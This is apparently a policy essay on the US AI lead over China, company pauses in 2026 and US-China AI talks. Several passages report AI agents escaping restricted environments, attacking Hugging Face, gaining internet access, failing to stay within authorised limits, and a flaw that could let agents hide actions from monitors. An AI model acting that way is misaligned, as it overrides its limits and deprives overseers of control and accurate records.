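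A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law focused on disclosure. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump's order against state laws. The act takes effect in January 2027. Neither state waited for the US lead to grow, and they had little reason to, since Alexander estimates that laws like these would shorten it by only days.

States are a weaker test than the federal government because governors aren't responsible for national defence and may care less about competition with China. Still, they show that a seven-month lead is enough for modest regulation when politicians want it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, writes that states have led AI regulation so far, fuelling a debate in Washington about whether federal law should override state law. Amodei wants any federal law to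 mainly set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas. thezvi agrees on frontier models but would let federal law replace state rules on subjects such as deepfakes and content labelling.

### Who promoted the race

Technology companies have warned about China for years, often when they wanted something from Washington. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the US behind Chinese competitors. He testified after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that the claim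 was "just being used as a sales pitch".

By 2025 companies were using the argument to support many different requests. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan, and did so in every policy proposal, including those for more data centres and looser copyright rules for training data. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda and oppose policies that might help China gain AI superiority. An advocacy group funded by Meta ran advertisements with a similar message.

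These companies' interests don't make the argument wrong. Chinese competition is real, and some of the people who warn about it sincerely fear a Chinese lead. But companies have used the same fear to support opposite policies. Anthropic argues for banning chip sales to China, while Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Transformer discloses a connection to one side of this dispute: its main funder has also supported think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's export controls.

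Most of these companies cited the race as a reason for the government to give them more money or fewer rules. Few asked it to widen the lead so that they could slow down. That supports the critics' suspicion that companies would mostly use a wider lead for something other than slowing down, although OpenAI and Anthropic have both since asked for binding rules.

### Does the lead last long enough to be worth it?

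Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against the idea that countries should give up safety rules to win the race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters treat every month gained as worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He argues that this makes sense only under three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that speed produces a durable lead, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

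His argument against the first is that AI spreads too quickly for anyone to keep an advantage. His main evidence, from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Percentage gaps like this one make the lead look shorter-lived than it is. Measured in months, the US lead has stayed fairly steady while both countries advanced.

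A narrower version of his argument holds. The US stays ahead by continually making new advances, but China matches each one about seven months later. If the US drops a safety rule to reach some capability a month sooner, it keeps that advantage for less than a year, while the rule may stay repealed for much longer. The temporary gain doesn't justify permanent deregulation. The lead can still help with safety, because seven months is enough time to act on a bad test result if the US is willing to let China come closer.

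On the second assumption, Abiri cites research on environmental regulation, including a review which found that such regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. The analogy is reasonable for rules on testing and disclosure, but weaker for rules on pacing, whose purpose is to slow AI progress.

His third objection is that racing without safeguards puts every country at greater risk, whichever one is ahead. He expects weaker rules to increase cyberattacks and misinformation first, then to help small groups build biological weapons, and eventually to lead to AI that nobody can control. If he is right, dangers from the US's own models would offset part of what it gains by outrunning China, and a wider lead would not protect Americans from a US model that escaped control.

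### What the companies did

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, that it would pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That competitor could be American, so even a long US lead over China might never satisfy the condition.

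Several slowdowns followed anyway. The percentages in the table show how much of a seven-month lead the US would have used if every American developer had stopped completely for the length of each slowdown. None of the slowdowns came close to a complete stop by every developer.

| Company and step | Date in 2026 | Length | Share of a seven-month lead | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic changes its policy on pausing | 24 February | No pause | None | Pausing depends on a significant lead over competitors |
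| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks | 7% | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | On hold on 18 August, restarted 28 August | At least 10 days | At least 5% | More evidence of alignment needed first |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | 5% | A research model gained limited internet access |
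| OpenAI shelves the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Indefinite | Unclear | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | November to January 2027 | At least six weeks | 20% | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| Anthropic stops using new frontier models for capabilities research at first | Announced 30 November | 14 days per model | 7% per model | Slowing recursive self-improvement |

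OpenAI had also paused some internal work on Astra in early August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). Later that month it tightened security in the environments where it trains and tests models, which caused significant costs and delays to research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its new monitoring is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern, and adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers. Even if that increase applied to all of OpenAI's compute, it would set the company back by less than a month under the earlier conversion.

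Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that about a month after the August improvements, a research model got past OpenAI's restrictions and the company stopped training again. This time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training 11 days after pausing it.

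The 11-day pause was therefore long enough to find and repair weaknesses, but it didn't show that the systems were secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified this.

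### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, in the second part of his essay on pacing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He said Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than the company had at the time, and that it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

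Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. It is also replacing some outside software with its own, improving its training data, and checking new algorithms before adopting them to see whether they would make models harder to monitor.

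This is a sensible use of the time, because better security takes months to build. The change in staffing may also slow Anthropic more than the training delay does, since experienced people now working on safety are no longer improving capabilities.

But Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research will continue during the delay. Lifland estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which is about 1% of a seven-month lead, whereas the full six weeks would be about 20%. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, even a complete six-week stop would only cancel out the extra progress the company makes in another six weeks.

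The 14-day wait is also shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei asked Congress to require of everyone, though he said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He optimistically supposes that, once recursive self-improvement begins, it would take six more generations of Claude to reach the capabilities he fears. The 14-day waits would then total at most 12 weeks, and the true delay would probably be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

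Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. In the forum discussion of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter wondered if the company was just moving between stages of its normal training cycle. Another replied that faking a pause so publicly would risk exposure by a whistleblower.

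Some evidence suggests the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for its stock market listing. Tech Trenches, otherwise scathing, accepts that something changed, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. However, funds that track stock indexes also had to buy the shares that day.

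### One company's delay and the national lead

The US lead depends on the best American model, whichever company makes it. If the leading American company pauses development, it delays the American frontier by no more than the length of the pause or its lead over its nearest American rival, whichever is shorter. For example, if Anthropic were one month ahead of OpenAI and stopped all development for six weeks, OpenAI would reach Anthropic's level after a month and then continue, so the pause would delay the frontier by one month. If Anthropic were not in the lead, its pause would not delay the frontier.

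American companies did not pause together in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second training pause. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker is a weak source that reposts material, but the releases fit the general pattern of continued progress at the frontier. In December 80,000 Hours still put the US lead at six and a half months, so there is no sign that the pauses noticeably shortened it.

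Delaying a model's release affects the frontier differently from delaying its training. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, meaning a commercial lead over other companies. Anthropic had the model internally during those months, and METR found that the company was improving its models unusually fast over a period that included them. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has again paused general releases of new frontier models, but this pause does not prevent it from building stronger ones.

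Anthropic ran into the same problem when it first held back a model. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

For this reason, both companies now want rules that apply to everyone. Amodei proposes a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, waiting periods before a new model helps to build its successors, and limits on the overall pace. Regulators could block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. In an essay published the same day, OpenAI proposed that companies should have to show sufficient safeguards before their models pass each new level of capability. It said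 shared standards would avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage (The Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026).

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who would enforce such laws, and that established companies would write rules their smaller competitors couldn't afford. The concern about officials is a good reason to limit regulators' powers and let companies appeal their decisions. The burden on smaller companies is easier to reduce, since the rules could apply only to developers with enough compute to build frontier models.

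### Why they slowed down

OpenAI's pauses followed security incidents and worrying test results. Altman said in August that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". He said the whole field would have to agree on standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. More than 1,000 technology workers had also signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown after the summer's attacks, The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports. OpenAI might well have paused even with a much smaller lead over China, since it would have been hard to keep training a model it could not contain.

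Anthropic's delay is better evidence for the value of a lead, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. According to thezvi's summary, he also argues that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI had become less worried about China because their measures against distillation were working. Neither company has confirmed this, but supporters of a lead would predict it.

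Competition at home seems to have constrained both companies more. OpenAI said its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and complained that it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Anthropic's policy on pausing also depends on its lead over any competitor. A longer US lead over China would not ease the pressure on a company that mainly fears losing customers to Google.

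Amodei also uses China to explain why he won't go further. He calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it lost that belief. thezvi asks whether he would support a pause that included every country. If not, even a very long lead over China would not persuade him to stop, though it might persuade him to accept a slower pace.

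### How far ahead is far enough?

Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, argued in December that the US may never consider its lead large enough to slow down. Nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Qian inferred from the policies meant to slow China down that the implicit answer was "a larger lead is always better."

Qian argues that people don't judge the race by the lead alone. They also worry about China's researchers, electricity and data, and about how quickly it turns AI into products or spreads it through its economy. Qian calls these worries the "but China" bundle. An official can accept that Chinese models are seven months behind and still oppose a slowdown because China generates more power, an objection that a larger lead in models wouldn't remove.

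Qian finds many of these worries exaggerated, including the idea that China's surveillance system gives its developers an advantage in data. Chinese accounts for only about 1.1% of web content, and platforms such as WeChat block outside data collectors, so Chinese and American companies train mostly on the same largely Western internet. Many recent improvements also depend on specialised training data, which American companies are better at producing. Qian warns that unless people address the underlying anxiety, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

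Some of the worries deserve more weight than Qian gives them. If China put AI into factories and weapons faster than the US did, a seven-month lead in models would be worth less, and the US might reasonably want a longer one before slowing down. But anyone who believes this should be able to say how much longer, because without a figure no lead could be shown to be enough.

The best reply is that American companies did slow down in 2026, when their lead was about seven months, without waiting for a 12-month lead. Anthropic's six-week delay used about a fifth of that lead, close to the quarter that the US used in Amodei's 2025 example. So some companies that are ahead will give up time for safety.

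This is a better reply to the most cynical critics than to Qian. The companies gave up little of the national lead, OpenAI acted mainly because of incidents, and each company can decide for itself when to resume. Qian asks about the government, the only body that could make all the companies slow down together. The federal government has not set the size of lead at which it would do so, though with today's lead it could already plan for a delay of about four months and keep a three-month safety margin.

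Congress may soon have to decide whether that is enough. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI development are growing. But a law would need either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

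## Whether a lead makes agreement with China more likely

A slowdown that China joined would not use up the US lead. If both countries halved their pace for two years, each would put off a year's worth of progress, whereas the US can count on putting off only four or five months' worth if it slows down alone and keeps some of its lead.

A lead would therefore be much more valuable if it helped the US get such an agreement. Some American officials believe China will negotiate about AI only with a stronger rival. Others think two countries agree to stop racing when neither is confident of winning.

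### Bargaining from ahead

According to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in May 2026, during Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing, that the US and China would set up some sort of protocol for AI safety. He said this was possible only because the US was ahead.

The usual reasoning is that a country that expects to lose a race has the most to gain from limiting it. A mutual limit would protect China from an American breakthrough that it couldn't match. Kyle Chan of Brookings gives another reason, based on American politics. He is quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* as saying that Trump's confidence in the US lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks. If Chan is right, whether the president believes the US is ahead matters more than the exact number of months.

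A lead also makes Chinese cheating less dangerous to the US. Suppose both countries agree to stop, but China secretly continues at full speed and inspectors take three months to find out. If the US started seven months ahead, it would still lead by four, but if it started only two months ahead, it would have fallen behind. China has no such protection if the US cheats, so it would need stricter monitoring than the US would.

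China's gain from a limit also depends on the kind of limit. If both countries stopped at the same level of capability, China would reach that level about seven months after the US, and the lead would disappear. If both halved their pace, the lead would grow from about seven months to about 14, because China would take twice as long to make the same progress. China would therefore have good reason to prefer a shared cap on capability, while the US would have good reason to prefer an equal slowdown.

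Bessent leads the American side of the talks, so he had a reason to credit his government's policies for them. His claim is also hard to test, because the US has been ahead every time the two governments have discussed AI. That includes November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

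### A truce between equals

Goldstein and Salib (2025) made the opposite argument in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, published on the law and national security website Lawfare soon after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed Washington. They compared the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, should probably run. If both are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should cancel it.

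This reasoning depends on countries caring more about avoiding a loss than about winning. Suppose each country values winning at 100, losing at −300, and a truce that preserves the present balance of power at 0. If the US has probability p of winning, racing has an expected value of 400p − 300 for the US, so it prefers a truce if p is below 75%. China likewise prefers a truce if its own chance of winning is below 75%. Both would therefore accept a truce if the US chance of winning were between 25% and 75%.

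The race could also end in a catastrophe, such as losing control of a powerful AI, with a payoff of −300 for each country. If the probability of catastrophe is q, racing is worth (1 − q)(400p − 300) − 300q to the US. A truce is still worth 0. The table shows how the risk of catastrophe changes the US decision. All the figures are invented.

| US chance of winning if there is no catastrophe | Value of racing to the US, no risk of catastrophe | With a 10% risk | With a 25% risk |
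|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −100 | −120 | −150 |
| 65% | −40 | −66 | −105 |
| 80% | 20 | −12 | −60 |
| 90% | 60 | 24 | −30 |

China prefers a truce in every case in the table. A wider American lead makes China more eager for one, as the leverage argument predicts. But a wider lead also makes the US less interested, and an agreement needs both countries. In this example, a US with a 90% chance of winning agrees to a truce only if it believes the risk of catastrophe is well above 10%.

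Goldstein and Salib add that each further step ahead may be worth more than the last. A country whose AI is 5% better than its rival's might gain an extra 5% of the world economy, while one whose AI is 10% better might gain 20%. Extra investment yields little when the two are level, particularly if the rival matches it, but a country that is already ahead has more reason to keep investing. If this is right, it undermines the plan to build a US lead of 12 to 24 months and then negotiate, because by then the US would have less reason to make a deal.

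Governments that are level in AI may not agree to a truce, even though it might be in their interest. After DeepSeek released R1, many Americans thought China had caught up, and the US government responded by trying harder to win. A close race can also make an agreement harder to trust, because a small amount of cheating could decide the outcome.

To keep the balance, Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control and equal shares of the profits. Both countries would get the most powerful AI at the same time. But the laboratory would have to remain at the frontier, or each government would suspect the other of having better AI. It would have to keep racing against private companies unless the two countries also limited those companies. The laboratory could therefore reduce the risk of war without adding time for safety work.

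### Deterrence by sabotage

Goldstein and Salib warn that a country expecting its rival to pull far ahead in AI could start a pre-emptive conflict, reasoning that war now is better than war after the rival has a clear advantage. It could also respond with a crash programme of its own, which would speed up frontier AI development.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on this danger. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that if one country tries to gain sole control of overwhelmingly powerful AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals could start with spying and covert interference in training runs,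 move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Knowing that its own project is vulnerable should deter each country from trying to dominate. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already roughly describes the situation, and want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and being more open with one another about their data centres.

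If they are right, a long lead is less secure than it looks, because the US would be most likely to be attacked just as its lead was about to become decisive. The threat could also persuade the US to accept limits it would otherwise refuse. But China would have to find the decisive project in time and correctly judge how close it was to success. An attack made too early might delay one company by weeks and start a war. Better security against theft would also make American projects harder to sabotage.

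If AI agents escape control, an accident like the attacks by OpenAI's agents could also look like sabotage. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it's unclear how either government would assure the other that the attack wasn't deliberate. Both countries need a way to give that assurance, whichever of them is ahead.

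### From Amodei's essay to Shenzhen

Beijing's first response to Amodei's September call for pacing was hostile. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in ...". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models now, even though he accepts that pacing would eventually require its cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

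Xiang raises a real difficulty with the plan, because Chinese officials are unlikely to see restrictions on China as preparation for cooperation. But their reaction to an American executive's essay poorly predicted what they would agree to with the American government.

Within two weeks, China's commerce ministry announced that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the governments agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In the official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said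 it would be in November. Neither statement mentions limits on AI development.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, described what the November round of US-China AI talks might cover (*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Wallstreetcn). The two sides would first discuss how to classify risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They would then need to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report one. The account also wanted more countries to join discussions of AI governance. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Abiri suggested a more demanding subject, namely what developers must do before they release a system.

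Bessent's aims overlapped with these. He said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would be useful, and might later help each country check that the other was keeping to an agreement. But they would not slow AI development in either country unless the governments also agreed on what to do when a model failed a test.

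Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The understanding did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

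The separate AI dialogue was due a week later. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November, but it is unclear whether the dialogue took place.

### What inspectors would have to check

A joint slowdown would require each country to know much more about the other's AI industry than it does now. Goldstein and Salib argue that this is feasible because the most powerful systems need industrial facilities that are easy to spot, and the two countries would need to monitor only the best models. They cite New START, the nuclear treaty under which the US and Russia verified cuts to their arsenals, though its inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

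Inspectors would naturally start with chips, because the size of a training run depends on how many chips a developer uses and for how long. A run that takes 100 days on 100,000 chips would take 1,000 days on 10,000 similar chips. If inspectors could be confident that a country had no more than 10,000 undeclared chips, they would know that it couldn't secretly complete such a run on them in much less than three years. They would also have to check how developers used the declared chips, perhaps by inspecting data centres and monitoring their workloads.

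Counting chips is harder than it sounds, partly because of smuggling. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Congress in December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). To declare those chips, Chinese companies would have to admit how they got them, so an agreement would probably need some kind of amnesty. Outsiders also know little about Chinese production. IFP's highest estimate of Huawei's output is more than two and a half times its lowest, and this uncertainty will matter more as Chinese factories produce more chips.

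Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on chips. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, after two years 100,000 chips could do what once took 900,000. The countries would have to keep lowering the limit or measure capabilities directly. Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to define a large training run, because a model's attempts at problems can look like ordinary use by customers, and a company can spread them across several data centres.

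Inspectors would therefore need access to more than buildings and electricity meters, and companies would resist. Anthropic let METR in but still redacted much of METR's key evidence, and it would hardly show Chinese inspectors more. Negotiators might realistically begin with declared chips and a few very large data centres, accept that some smaller projects would go undetected, and set the permitted pace well below the level at which those projects could decide the race. A lead would help the US tolerate the remaining uncertainty, but it wouldn't reassure China that American companies were complying.

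### Export controls as an offer and a grievance

Export controls give the US something to trade. It could offer China more chips in exchange for inspections and a joint slowdown. By the conversion used earlier, letting Chinese companies double their compute would shorten the US lead by about three months. That might be worth accepting for an agreement that delayed dangerous AI everywhere by a year.

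The US would need to structure such a deal carefully, because if China broke it, the US could cut off access to rented chips but couldn't take back chips it had delivered. Officials decide case by case under the November rule on overseas data centres, so Washington could in principle make approval depend on inspections and withdraw it if China refused them. Rentals would also bring more Chinese training into data centres where outsiders could monitor it.

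The offer may lose value as China develops its own chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can legally buy. He still thought Chinese chipmakers were many years behind. Anews reports that Alibaba is using its own chips to train the next version of its flagship model. A US government that waits for a longer lead before negotiating could get fewer concessions in exchange for chips.

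The controls are also one of China's main complaints. The Commerce Department issued its rental rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. In early December, according to Anews, a foreign ministry spokesman warned against building a "technological iron curtain".

China could retaliate by restricting minerals that American industry needs. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new rule, and that the suspension of China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US was due to expire in late November. Such a dispute could easily disrupt AI talks within the trade negotiations. But pressure may also keep Beijing negotiating. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist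 at the investment bank Natixis, told the newspaper that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team.

So far, neither government has publicly offered to exchange looser controls for limits on AI development. Controls give China no reason to accept a slowdown if Washington intends to keep them whatever China does. Anthropic wants controls to sustain a lead over several years, so they would be hard to offer as a concession. Supporters of a lead would have to decide how much of it to give up in exchange for a joint slowdown.

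### Talks without limits

The events of 2026 give the leverage argument some support. China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel even though the US was ahead and had tightened its controls, so the lead and the restrictions at least did not prevent talks.

They may not have caused them either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the September agreement dealt specifically with AI incidents. Yuyuan Tantian's account of the talks also emphasises models escaping control. Both governments could want a warning system for such events even if their companies were equally advanced. The lead changed little between May and November, so it can't explain much of the progress between those dates.

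The record on actual limits fits Goldstein and Salib's account of a leader's incentives better. The US lead may have made Trump comfortable with talks, but it has not made him willing to slow down. The Straits Times reported that he said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

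This doesn't show that a smaller lead would have produced a truce. Trump might have rejected limits in a close race too, and Washington's reaction to R1 suggests the US would have tried to go faster. The US has not publicly proposed a binding slowdown, so it is also unclear whether China would accept one. Chan told AFP that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

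The two governments have a few chances to go further. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The February deadline for licences to rent chips to Chinese companies will give Washington an early chance to ask for something in return.
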